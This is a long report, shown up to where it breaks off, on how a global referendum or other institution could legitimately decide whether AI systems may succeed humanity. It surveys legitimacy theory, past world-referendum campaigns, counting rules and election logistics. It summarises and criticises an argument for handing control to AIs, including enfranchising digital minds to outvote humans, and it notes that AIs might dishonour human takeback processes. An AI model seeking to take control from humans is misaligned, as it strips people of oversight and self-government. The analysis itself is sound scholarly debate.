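# Institutions proposed for legitimate global decisions about humanity's long-term future

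## The choice, and what would give a procedure authority over it

AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity as the beings who hold and shape the future, whether or not humans die out. Some writers think humanity should one day permit it, at least under the right conditions. Others think nobody may bring it about without humanity's consent. But humanity has no established way of consenting to anything. Those who want consent have to invent or adapt a procedure: a global referendum, a world parliament, a global citizens' assembly (ordinary people, picked by lottery, who hear evidence and make recommendations), a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, or the agreement of every state.

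These procedures differ in who takes part, how their views count and what force the result has. To compare them, we need to know what they would decide and what could make the decision binding on people who opposed it.

### What there is to decide

Succession covers more than extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bales's account of three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might dominate humans by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them, which for Bales means that AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement alone is enough for succession. People could live long, comfortable lives and choose their own jobs and friends, but still have no say in where civilisation goes.

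A procedure could permit succession, forbid it, or leave the matter open. Leaving it open would still require someone to prevent succession in the meantime. If companies keep building more capable systems, and governments and firms keep handing them more of the work, succession could happen without anyone having chosen it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would do roughly this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also track AI chips and restrict some research, potentially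 for decades. The upper limit is strict, since the paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times that much computation.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and that a small council can adapt quickly. Those are good reasons to expect the hold to work, but they do not explain why people in Brazil or Nigeria should regard the council's decisions as binding. Even the cautious option therefore raises the question of authority.

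### The case for handing over

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for permission in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. The author wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, for three reasons. Designers can aim for virtue when they build an AI, whereas evolution did not select for it. AIs will probably become far more intelligent than people. Rapid technological change may also require decisions faster than humans can make them.

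These AIs would keep reflecting on ethics and revising their values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a future under human control would probably waste most of the good it could achieve and might neglect the suffering of digital minds, meaning AI systems that can feel.

The proposal concerns future AIs, not today's chatbots. The author would first want strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, along with philosophical skill, stable preferences, great cognitive superiority and a record of good decisions on smaller matters. The transfer might be gradual, much as each generation takes over from its parents, so there might be nothing to vote on. But Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handoff to include some discrete decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. A procedure for consent could apply to a step like that.

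Would handoff disenfranchise humans? Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans would lose control of most important decisions, and replies in three ways.

The main reply is that nearly all future sentient beings will probably be digital, so a world that keeps power in human hands risks excluding almost everyone. One promising route to handoff is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would outvote us. Using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, the author concludes that handoff might benefit billions of beings for each human it disenfranchised.

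Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the cosmos. The author doubts that voting matters much in itself, since we already delegate decisions to representatives and exclude children from voting, and nobody thinks the public must vote on which cancer treatments to develop.

The reply about numbers shows only that humans would wrong digital minds by creating them in vast numbers and then ignoring them. Those minds do not exist yet, and people could avoid the wrong by creating fewer of them or none. Whether to create this new majority is part of the choice, so its interests cannot settle in advance who gets to choose. The compromise also leaves open who decides, because somebody would have to agree to it on humanity's behalf. Handing decisions to AIs may also differ from delegating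 them to representatives, whom voters can dismiss. Bentham's Bulldog partly concedes this, and recommends that an early handoff include a legal process for humans to take back control, like a constitutional convention. But if AIs already run the legal system, that process works only as long as they honour it.

### Two demands for consent

Anthony Aguirre takes the opposite view. He is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent the creation of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks such systems would become a replacement species and the future would belong to them, even if they did what their makers wanted.

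Aguirre writes that people may eventually choose to build more "sovereign" systems, once they have the scientific understanding and the governance to do so safely, but that "such a momentous and irreversible decision" belongs to "humanity as a whole" and should not emerge from a race between companies and nations. He wants governments to impose the limits in the meantime. In his summary, he identifies who should make the later decision but not how they would make it.

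The same gap appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The statement does not define buy-in or specify a threshold, a method of measurement, or which public must give it.

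A poll is one candidate. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports a survey in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Aguirre says in the release that AI developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK", and that his institute did. But the poll covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, adds that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. If he reached that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, he counted people with no opinion as opponents.

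Another problem with treating buy-in of this kind as consent to succession is that the Statement concerns superintelligence that people can control, and an AI that humans control has not succeeded them. Somebody could vote for controllable superintelligence and still strongly oppose succession by AI.

### Legitimacy, acceptance, power and being right

Legitimacy here means the right of a procedure to settle a question for people, including those who disagree with the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes this moral sense from the one many social scientists use, following Max Weber, which refers to people's beliefs about authority. The second sense is called acceptance here, meaning that people treat a decision as rightful. Few decisions survive without acceptance, but people have accepted plenty of rulers who had no right to rule, and they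 sometimes reject decisions that do bind them.

Power also differs from authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) describes an example from the philosopher David Estlund in which a dictator's child gives you an order, and the father's government will respond with violence if you ignore it. You have a strong reason to comply, but the child has no authority over you. A company that could build humanity's successors before anyone could stop it would be in much the same position as the child.

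Being right does not obviously confer authority either. A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs the inhabitants justly. He thinks its rule remains unjustified because the inhabitants never agreed to it. His critics respond that our intuitions about the case may reflect the injustice and violence that real annexations nearly always bring. Someone who replaced humanity with AIs without asking, and whose AIs then built a better world, would resemble Simmons's annexing state. Conversely, a fair procedure can produce a bad decision that people still have a duty to respect.

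### Three sources of authority

According to *Public Conception of Political Authority*, the most prominent kinds of justification in political philosophy for a procedure's right to decide are consent, fair procedure and reason.

Consent works like a promise. In John Locke's view, people are naturally free, and nobody may command them without their consent. By consenting, they transfer some of their power over their own lives to a government. But Locke held that consent cannot empower a government "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. If succession meant extinction, a follower of Locke could reasonably say that no vote or signature would make it rightful. It is much less clear that his limit would forbid a peaceful transfer of control that left humans safe and rich.

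Hardly anyone has actually consented to their government, which is a familiar difficulty for consent theory. Locke appealed to tacit consent, which people give by staying put and not objecting. Simmons replies that silence counts only if everyone understands that it will count, people know how and when to object, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of objecting are not too severe. The public's present silence about AI fails the first condition, because nobody who uses a chatbot thinks they are agreeing to humanity's replacement. David Hume compared the citizen who "chooses" to remain in a country to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A person who objects to AI succession has even less choice, because they cannot move to another planet.

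Requiring explicit consent from every individual would avoid these problems, but it would also give everyone a veto, including people who refuse for bad reasons. Thomas Christiano's democratic theory tries to respect people's opinions without giving each person a veto. When people disagree but need a common arrangement, he argues, nobody can have their way entirely. The fair solution is a process in which each person has an equal vote and a robustly equal opportunity to take part in the deliberation. Anyone who then defies the result claims more say than everybody else, and so treats the others as inferiors. It also matters that people can see this equality, because they will never agree about which outcome would have been just.

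This seems to me the most natural basis for a world vote, but it has limits. On Christiano's account, a majority has no authority to destroy the basic equality that its authority comes from. He also doubts that the theory applies straightforwardly to the whole world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, he and Stefan Sciaraffa note that societies have very different stakes and bargaining power in the international system, which also lacks the parties and associations that working democracies depend on. They set out fair negotiation among states that represent their people well as a substitute standard, and suggest that the current system is not very legitimate by it.

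Joseph Raz bases authority on reasons that people already have. A taxpayer, for example, has reason to pay a fair share towards public services but is poorly placed to calculate it. If she would come closer to paying that share by following the tax authority's rules than by relying on her own judgment, the authority has a claim on her obedience. Raz thinks this is the normal way to justify authority. The justification has to be made separately for each person and subject, so the same body may bind one person and not another, or bind people on tax and not on religion.

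Bentham's Bulldog makes an argument for handoff that is similar in structure. If AIs judge moral questions better than we do, a human veto over their decisions would be like a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But Raz makes an exception, which could be decisive here, for matters where it is more important that people act on their own judgment than that they get the best result. Government psychologists might be able to pick better friends for you than you would, but you should still pick your own. Those who demand consent must think the future of the species is such a matter, at least to a considerable extent. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the stakes are too large to put people's own judgment ahead of the best result.

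Raz acknowledges in *The Problem of Authority* that many people found his account implausible, and Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that it cannot explain why democratic decisions have authority. Applying the account to succession also raises a practical worry. People would need to know that the AIs judge better before handing over to them, but on moral questions they have no agreed answers to check the AIs' judgments against.

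### Who belongs to the demos

The demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a decision. There are two competing principles for deciding who belongs to it. Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Under the all-subjected principle, the people bound by the resulting law should have the vote.

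The all-affected and all-subjected principles give similar answers for most national laws, but they could give very different ones for AI succession. Suppose one country's parliament passed a law allowing a local company to build humanity's successors. The law would bind people in that country but affect everyone on Earth. A strict reading of the all-subjected principle might leave the rest of the world without a vote. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct that principle sympathetically and still find serious difficulties in it. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. I think the all-affected principle is clearly the better guide to AI succession.

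The principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it has a well-known problem. Who is affected depends on which options are considered, so somebody has to choose the options before anyone knows who should be choosing. This is largely not a problem for succession, because any plausible version would affect every living person. People not yet born cannot take part, although the decision may determine what their lives are like or whether they exist.

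Decisions also affect some people more than others. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether votes should be weighted accordingly. One rule they consider would weight each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests. A twenty-year-old might then claim a heavier vote on succession than a ninety-year-old. Another rule, from Goodin and Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like, so those who cared most about succession could use much of theirs on it.

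Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal world would need no limit on who votes, but that the logic of democracy itself limits what they may vote on. Such a limit might rule out a vote to end human self-government, though this extends his point.

### Five working tests

The debate among these theories is unresolved, so this report evaluates the institutions without waiting for it to be settled. The report uses five tests of its own, listed below, which draw on the theories above. Someone who holds only one of those theories will care about some of the tests more than others.

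- Inclusion: can every living person in the demos take part, or at least have a fair chance of taking part, whatever country they live in? A poll of Americans fails this however well the pollsters conduct it.
- Equal weight: does each person's view count the same? A procedure that gives every state one vote treats states equally, and for that very reason treats the citizens of large and small states unequally.
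- Informed choice: do participants understand the options, hear the best arguments on each side and answer without fear? Some proposals would have AI systems run the consultation, in which case one also has to ask who is informing the public about whom.
- Mandate: has anyone authorised this body to decide this particular question? Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom and makes a proposal. The board's silence does not amount to agreement, because he had no standing to ask.
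- Power to correct a mistake: if the decision turns out badly, can people undo it? Part of the usual case for majority rule is that today's losers can win next time. A right to take back control from AIs counts only if humans could still use it.

The tests can conflict. A small panel may study the question for months but exclude almost everyone, while a world referendum would include far more people but could hardly give each of them months of study. The three answers also fare differently on the last test, because governments can repeal a ban or end a moratorium, but permission may be impossible to withdraw once someone has acted on it. Bentham's Bulldog disputes this asymmetry, pointing out that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is a fair reason to worry about a permanent ban, but a much weaker reason not to wait.

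Feasibility is separate from the five tests. A procedure might pass all of them as designed but be impossible to hold in half the world. A council of two governments could perhaps start work fairly soon, but it would fail the inclusion test.

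## World referendums: who has proposed them and how votes would be counted

A world referendum would put one question to every adult on Earth. It is the most literal way to ask for humanity's consent, and nobody has ever held one. Campaigners have proposed several, which differ in who would call the vote and whether the result would be binding.

In 1908 Klas Pontus Arnoldson, a Swedish pacifist who won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, promoted a global referendum as a way to abolish national armed forces and create a single world police force. Andreas Bummel, who directs the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, cited this precedent at a World Academy of Art and Science panel in February 2021. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Panel explores a global referendum* (2021), he asked the other speakers about the purpose of such a vote, which could be a symbolic expression of world opinion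 or could make law.

### Operation Dismantle and the Canadian votes

T. James Stark and Peter Brown founded Operation Dismantle in Canada in 1977 to press governments to end the nuclear arms race. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Dismantle* lists a UN-sponsored world referendum on disarmament among the group's main projects. The General Assembly would call the vote. The campaigners were relying on public pressure, since a yes vote would not have forced any government to disarm.

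Operation Dismantle's argument resembles Aguirre's argument about AI. A UN special session had declared that "mankind" faced a choice between disarmament and annihilation. In *National Security in the Nuclear Age* (1981), Operation Dismantle concluded that the choice belonged to mankind, not national governments, and that a referendum is the obvious way to let people choose between two alternatives.

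In 1979 the group's director spent three months in New York talking to 50 national delegations, only about a third of the Assembly's membership. He came away convinced that well over two thirds of the Assembly would support the proposal. He wanted Canada to introduce it, but Flora MacDonald, the external affairs minister, replied that this would not be "appropriate" because holding referendums was not "Canadian practice".

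The campaigners then turned to cities. Ottawa's council agreed in December 1981 to put a disarmament question to its residents, and Mayor Marion Dewar wrote to 1,043 Canadian mayors urging their councils to do the same, as Science for Peace's *City Referendum On Global Nuclear Disarmament* (1982) records. Toronto followed in January. *Ontario and Sask. say yes to peace*, a newspaper report of the first results, gives the group's own count for Ontario as 75.8% in favour across 78 municipalities. There were eventually 195 local votes, with 76.2% in favour.

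Councils held these votes alongside their ordinary elections, but they had no authority over nuclear weapons. Bill Vander Zalm, British Columbia's municipal affairs minister, objected that disarmament was a federal responsibility and that citizens could sue councils for misusing civic funds. Stark later described the votes as "consultative". The federal government still allowed cruise missile tests over Canada. Operation Dismantle challenged the tests in court, lost in the Supreme Court in 1985 and disbanded in 1989.

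The dispute over the tests produced a good argument for referendums in general. The Peace Calendar, a Canadian peace newspaper, reported in September 1983 that Operation Dismantle wanted a binding national vote on them. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had said he would reconsider only if a majority of Canadians opposed the tests, and that only a federal election fought mainly on NATO membership could show this. Operation Dismantle answered that a general election also decides who governs and turns on many regional issues, so it cannot settle one specific question. The same argument applies to AI succession, because voters who elect a government over taxes and hospitals have not been asked whether AI systems should replace them.

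### Votes without governments, and votes that governments would run

Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, convened a World People's Conference on Climate Change in Cochabamba in April 2010. It drew activists from around the world who were unhappy with what governments had done at the Copenhagen climate summit, and one of their working groups drafted a world referendum. Global Issues' *Wanted* (2010), a news report from the conference, gives April 2011 as the planned date. Civil society organisations would run the vote according to the customs of each area. The organisers hoped some states would help but did not think they needed that help.

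Bolivia sent the conclusions of the Peoples' World Conference on Climate Change to the UN secretary-general and asked him to circulate them as a General Assembly document (covering letter to the *Peoples' Agreement*, 2010). Circulating a document does not commit any government to anything. In 2011 Bolivia was still presenting the referendum at UN climate talks, arguing that those affected should have a voice. There is no sign that the worldwide vote took place. If it had, the results would have been difficult to add up, because groups working by different local rules would have had no common list of voters or common way to stop people from voting twice.

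Stark had meanwhile moved his own campaign online and changed its subject. His new group, Vote World Parliament, asked visitors to its website whether they supported a directly elected world parliament with power to legislate on global issues. In a press release, *Website voting booths in 53 languages for global referendum on world democracy*, the group set a minimum of two billion votes, about half the world's adults. It claimed that the result might count as "a legally binding mandate under international law" if two thirds voted yes. At the minimum turnout, about 1.3 billion people, a third of the world's adults, could have bound the rest.

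The legal claim is weak because individuals cannot conclude treaties and their actions do not count towards customary international law (Murphy and Organ, 2023, *Global Participatory Democracy through a UN World Citizens' Initiative*). Stark replied that a successful referendum would itself be the first "world law" and would override all earlier law. But that assumes the voters already had the authority that the vote was supposed to give them. One could answer that all people together are the source of any law, but this is much less convincing when the voters are only the third of humanity who chose to vote yes on a website.

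The campaign never got near its target. The February 2011 issue of its newsletter, *The WorldVoter*, reported 21,663 votes, and the organisers expected hundreds or even thousands more a day that year. The January 2013 issue reported 22,165, an increase of 502 in almost two years. About 95% of the votes were yes, which mainly reflects who visits the website of a campaign for a world parliament.

Other proposals would rely on official bodies. *Global vote* (2018), a two-sentence entry from the Global Challenges Foundation, proposes that the UN organise referendums on issues of key importance to humanity, especially those in the Paris climate agreement and the Sustainable Development Goals. It contains no voting rule and leaves open whether governments would have to comply. The UN has not organised such a vote.

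The Constitution for the Federation of Earth is a draft world constitution from the world federalist movement. National legislatures would ratify it provisionally, and each country's people would then give final ratification in a referendum. A simple majority would be enough if at least 25% of eligible voters took part, so slightly more than an eighth of a country's electorate could bind it to a world government. No state has ratified the document. An elections act on Fandom's *Dream World* wiki, which appears to belong to the same scheme, would have world officials hold global referendums alongside elections to a world parliament.

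The World Academy's panel in 2021 only discussed next steps, mostly building an online platform that could help prepare for global referendums. Its members also disagreed briefly about delegated voting. Mariana Todorova presented software that lets people delegate their votes, while Liberato Bautista argued against any representation by proxy. Garry Jacobs, the academy's chief executive, ended by saying that the academy might set up a working group.

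### The World Citizens' Initiative

Bummel advised the panel to start smaller, with a mechanism that lets citizens put a proposal on the UN's agenda but leaves the decision to governments. Organ and Murphy (2019) designed this three-step World Citizens' Initiative in *A Voice for Global Citizens*, for a campaign that Democracy Without Borders runs with two other organisations.

1. Registration. At least ten people form an organising committee, with members from three Asian states, two African, one Eastern European, two Latin American and two from the UN's "Western European and Others" group. Politicians and official representatives of campaign groups may not join. The committee writes its proposal as a draft UN resolution, and a new administrative board checks that it fits the purposes of the UN Charter.
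2. Collecting support. The committee has 18 months to gather five million signatures. These must include 0.5% of the population in each of ten states, spread across the regions in the same pattern. Signatories give their date of birth and place of residence, and officials verify a random sample.
3. Submission and response. The proposal goes automatically onto the agenda of the General Assembly, or of the Security Council if it concerns peace and security. That body must draft a resolution in reply and vote on it, and states must publish explanations of their votes. They remain free to vote no.

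Article 22 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up the board without amending the Charter. Organ and Murphy doubt that the law requires a two-thirds vote for this, but they recommend one because the proposal is meant to make the UN more democratic.

Five million people were less than 0.1% of the world's population in 2019. Their support may well be enough to justify a debate, but it does not amount to humanity's consent. Organ and Murphy accept the general point, noting that Switzerland holds a referendum after a successful initiative partly because its signatories are a small share of the public. They suggest that a world parliamentary assembly or a citizens' assembly could play a role similar to the referendum's at the UN.

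Their model is the European Citizens' Initiative, which since 2012 has let a million EU citizens invite the European Commission to propose a law. Its record is mixed. A campaign for a right to water influenced the EU's drinking water rules, though less than its organisers had hoped. The organisers of another campaign, One of Us, collected over two million signatures and challenged the Commission's response in court. Murphy and Organ warn that a world version without tangible influence could become a "democratic veneer" that damages the UN's legitimacy.

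In January 2021, a UN office that had consulted the public for the UN's 75th anniversary recommended a citizens' proposal mechanism or some other permanent consultation tool. Democracy Without Borders later asked governments to include a citizens' initiative in the UN's Pact for the Future. According to Murphy and Organ, no global institution had given citizens a formal part in its decisions as of late 2023. If a citizens' initiative existed, opponents of AI succession could use it to make the Assembly vote on a moratorium, and supporters of a referendum could use it to propose a referendum with their own wording.

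### Who writes the question

Campaigners who write their own referendum questions tend to make them hard to vote against. Science for Peace's *Disarmament Referenda in Canada* (1982) records that the Canadian ballots asked people whether they supported "the goal of general disarmament" and whether they would "mandate" their government to negotiate and carry out "balanced steps" towards it. Voters could give only one answer to both parts. Someone who liked the goal but distrusted the Soviet Union had to guess what "balanced" would mean in practice.

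The first draft question from Cochabamba asked whether people agreed with "re-establishing harmony with nature". Few people would disagree, and a government could not have derived a policy from the answers. Ian Mackinnon, who reported on the working group, says the debate kept moving from the environment to war and military occupation before the group settled on five questions.

Surveys have a similar problem because their results depend on how the proposal is described. Democracy Without Borders reported in January 2026 that more people supported than opposed "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues" in 85 of the 101 countries it covered. Researchers in Oxford and Dublin asked about a democratic world government focused on global challenges and found average support of 56% in free countries and 75% in partly free or unfree ones, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin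 research*. Because the proposals were described as "democratic" or "citizen-elected", people's answers are weak evidence of whether they would support a world government that turned out otherwise. The gap between description and outcome could be wider still for AI succession, since "Should wise and benevolent AIs guide the future?" and "Should AI systems replace humanity?" might describe the same plan.

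A yes-or-no ballot also fits the choice badly, since people could permit succession, forbid it for good or wait to decide. Suppose 40% want to permit it, 35% want to wait and 25% want to forbid it. If the most popular option wins, humanity permits succession although 60% did not want to. In a run-off between permitting and waiting, those who want a ban would presumably vote to wait, and waiting would win by 60% to 40%. Whoever chooses the voting method could therefore determine the outcome.

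Someone also has to decide what a failed vote means. Rejecting a proposal to permit succession could ban it, or could leave things as they were, with companies free to carry on. Supporters might demand another vote the following year. Unless the ballot explains what happens if the proposal fails, people won't know what effect voting no would have.

### Counting the votes

In a hypothetical referendum, everyone votes on a proposal to permit succession. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are eight billion voters, which is more than the real number of adults, spread across 192 states. All states within a group vote in the same proportions.

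| Group | Voters | In favour | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 giant states | 2.8 billion | 70% | 1.96 billion |
| 40 states | 4.0 billion | 55% | 2.20 billion |
| 150 states | 1.2 billion | 40% | 0.48 billion |
| World | 8.0 billion | 58% | 4.64 billion |

The proposal passes comfortably by head count. Christiano's argument that each person should have an equal say supports this rule. Succession would happen to people, and it is hard to see why a person's vote on it should count for more because she lives in a small country. Murphy and Organ also treat the individual as the ultimate source of democratic legitimacy. But the two giant states supply 42% of the yes votes, and support in the rest of the world is only 51.5%. If either government had misled its citizens or frightened them into voting yes, everyone else would have to live with the result.

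Under a double majority, the same proposal fails because it wins in only 42 states and needs 97. Murphy and Organ defend a mild version of this rule for their citizens' initiative, which would need support from a minimum number of individuals and from a spread of states and regions. They argue that support could otherwise come from one part of the world, and that states are the ones that will have to respond. Bummel (2018), in *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century*, applies the same idea to a world legislature, with one chamber for states and another for citizens.

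The drawback is that a small minority could block everyone else. If the 150 smaller states were all the same size, each would have eight million voters. Half the voters in 96 of them could stop the proposal, and those 384 million people would be less than 5% of the world. Counting majorities by region instead of by state would reduce this problem while still preventing two countries from deciding for everyone.

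A two-thirds supermajority would also defeat the proposal, since it has 58%. Organ and Murphy observe that initiatives usually need more support when they create stronger obligations. In Hungary, 50,000 signatures put an item on parliament's agenda, while 200,000 trigger a binding referendum. The same reasoning suggests that permission for succession should need more than a bare majority. But a two-thirds rule gives each no vote twice the weight of a yes vote, so it favours whatever happens when a proposal fails. If the same people were asked whether to forbid succession, at most 42% would vote yes, and that proposal would fail too. Supporters of a supermajority for permission therefore need to say who would prevent succession when the vote falls short.

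The example so far assumes that everyone votes, which would not happen. If turnout were 60% in every state, a 58% yes vote would represent about 35% of the electorate. The result would stand under a rule that half the electorate must take part, but not under a rule that half the electorate must vote yes. At that turnout, the stricter rule would require 83% of the votes cast. The case for the stricter rule rests on consent. Simmons sets demanding conditions for treating silence as agreement, and someone who never heard about the vote or could not reach a polling station would not meet them. The case against it is that it counts everyone who doesn't vote as an opponent, including people with no preference.

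Under the weaker turnout rule, opponents of succession would do better to boycott the vote than to take part in it. The no voters are about 25% of the electorate. They lose if they all vote, but if they all stay at home, turnout drops to 35% and the referendum is void. Governments that wanted the referendum to fail could also decline to hold it.

Somebody must therefore choose the counting rule before the votes come in, and people can often guess which rule will suit them. If the General Assembly chose it by one vote per state, the 150 smaller states would have 78% of the votes and a strong reason to insist on a double majority, whereas the populous states could insist on a head count if the world's voters chose the rule by head count.

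## Whether the whole world could hold a free vote

Counting rules assume that people can vote freely and that officials report the votes honestly. The closest thing to a world referendum is a general election in India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. India's 2024 election gives a rough idea of the scale of a world vote, though a world vote would be harder to run.

### India's election, six times over

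The Election Commission of India's *Atlas 2024* (2025) records 979.8 million registered voters and 646.4 million votes in the 2024 general election, a turnout of 66.1%. The election had 1,052,664 polling stations, the highest of them in a Himalayan village at 15,256 feet. Voting took place in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June, which, according to the website New Media Comm, let the government move troops, officials and voting machines around the country.

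The chief election commissioner put the workforce for India's 2024 general election at 15 million polling and security staff, with nearly 400,000 vehicles (NDTV, 2024). Factly's *The 2024 Lok Sabha Elections are Estimated to Involve 12 million Personnel* gives a lower estimate of 12 million. Mukherjee's *General Election 2024* puts the number of voting machines at 5.5 million.

The cost of India's 2024 general election depends on what one includes. Scroll reported that the government wanted to raise its election budget for 2023–24 to 53.3 billion rupees, or about $640 million. That figure leaves out some public spending, because the 2025–26 budget still contained money for the same election, according to Rediff's *Law ministry allocated Rs 1,400 cr for 2024 LS polls, new EVMs* (2025). N. Bhaskara Rao, who has tracked Indian election spending for 35 years, estimated a total of 1.35 trillion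 rupees, or about $16 billion, which covers spending by parties and candidates as well as the government, according to India TV (2024).

To scale these numbers up, we need the number of adults in the world. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) uses UN data to put the world's population at 8.25 billion. Its age figures imply that roughly 2.4 billion people are under 18, which leaves about 5.8 billion adults. Dividing that by India's 979.8 million registered voters gives a multiplier of about 5.9.

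| | India, 2024 | World, at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Electorate | 980 million | 5.8 billion |
| Votes | 646 million | 3.8 billion |
| Polling stations | 1.05 million | 6.2 million |
| Staff | 12–15 million | 71–89 million |
| Voting machines | 5.5 million | 32 million |
| Government budget, 2023–24 only | $0.64 billion | $3.8 billion |
| All spending, including campaigns | $16 billion | $94 billion |

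Even the highest cost comes to about $16 per adult, which the world's governments could afford together. But scaling up from India assumes that the rest of the world is similar, when it differs in several ways.

India has a single election commission, seven decades of practice and a government that can send police from one state to another. Few governments would let foreign police guard their polling stations, and some countries are at war or have no government that controls the whole territory. If the world shared a workforce of India's size and moved it from region to region, voting would take about 260 days (India's 44 days times 5.9), and the last voters would have eight months more news than the first.

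A world referendum would also have a single total, so a disputed ballot box in any country could affect the whole result. India held 543 separate contests, and a dispute over one seat did not affect the others. The closest contest, in Mumbai North West, had a margin of 48 votes. A referendum would be simpler in one respect, because the ballot would need only one question, whereas India had 8,360 candidates.

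### From the electoral roll to the last appeal

No electoral roll exists for the whole world, though most countries keep their own. If officials merged the national rolls, people with two nationalities might appear twice, and refugees and stateless people might not appear at all. People who live abroad are also easily missed. India's roll had only 119,389 overseas electors, although millions of its citizens live in other countries. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections and would have to build a roll from other records.

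Voters would then have to prove who they are. The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Over half of them are children, so the figure for adults is probably below 400 million, or 7% of the world's adults. People without ID are concentrated in poor countries. About one adult in five in Sub-Saharan Africa has no ID, and in Niger women are up to 20 percentage points less likely than men to have one. Officials could accept sworn statements from neighbours in place of ID, and could mark voters' fingers with ink, as India does, to stop people voting twice.

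Impersonation seems manageable where officials are competent. Deccan Herald reports that 9,634 Indians in 2024 cast "tendered" votes, the kind cast when somebody else has already voted in the voter's name. That is about one vote in 67,000, though the count misses cases where the real voter never turned up.

Voters also need to know what they are voting on. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people are offline, and that only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Radio and public meetings could reach many of the others. Censorship is harder to get around. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of political systems from Sweden's V-Dem Institute, finds that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, and that government censorship of the media has worsened in 44 countries over ten years.

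The 74% includes India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. Counting India as a democracy would lower the share to about 56%. Our World in Data, using V-Dem's classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for 1.4 billion of that decline. V-Dem calls India an "electoral" autocracy because it holds multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards. A free vote would be harder to hold in closed autocracies, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Afghanistan. Closed autocracies have 2.3 billion people, 28% of the world's population, and their governments could largely control what people heard about AI succession. In freer countries, voters would face other pressures, including AI systems designed to persuade them.

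The next requirement is a secret ballot. The equipment is simple, but voters must also believe that their votes are secret, since a person who thinks the government can see her vote may vote as the government wants. Secrecy also makes votes harder to buy, because the buyer cannot check how the person voted. This matters even in India, where about a quarter of election spending goes to voters as gifts, alcohol or cash, according to the Swiss publication Global Challenges.

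A single government could do the most damage by falsifying the count. Suppose a government with 17% of the world's adults, roughly China's share, reports a 95% turnout and a 99% yes vote, while turnout elsewhere is 66%, as in India. This would add about 940 million yes votes to about 3.2 billion votes from the rest of the world, and the proposal would pass with only 36% support outside that country. A double majority would guard against this particular fraud.

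Auditors would need access to every country to detect such fraud. India had 1,710 counting observers, and officials repeated the vote at 40 polling stations. Foreign observers generally need an invitation, and a government that planned to invent votes would be unlikely to give them free access. Honest error is a smaller concern. About 1.06 million Indian votes, 0.16% of the total, were invalid or went uncounted. A similar share would affect the result of a world vote only if it were extremely close.

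Finally, a world referendum would need someone to settle disputes. Indian voters and candidates can take theirs to court, but no court has jurisdiction over a world referendum. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its authority. The organisers would need a new tribunal that could order a recount or a fresh vote inside a country whose government objected.

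### East Timor and South Sudan

People have held free votes on lasting choices in very difficult places. Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In May 1999 Indonesia, Portugal and the UN agreed to let its people choose between autonomy within Indonesia and separation. The UN ran the vote on 30 August. About 98.6% of registered voters took part, and 78.5% rejected autonomy. To protect villages from reprisals, officials mixed the ballots and counted them all in Dili, the capital, so that nobody could tell how a particular village had voted.

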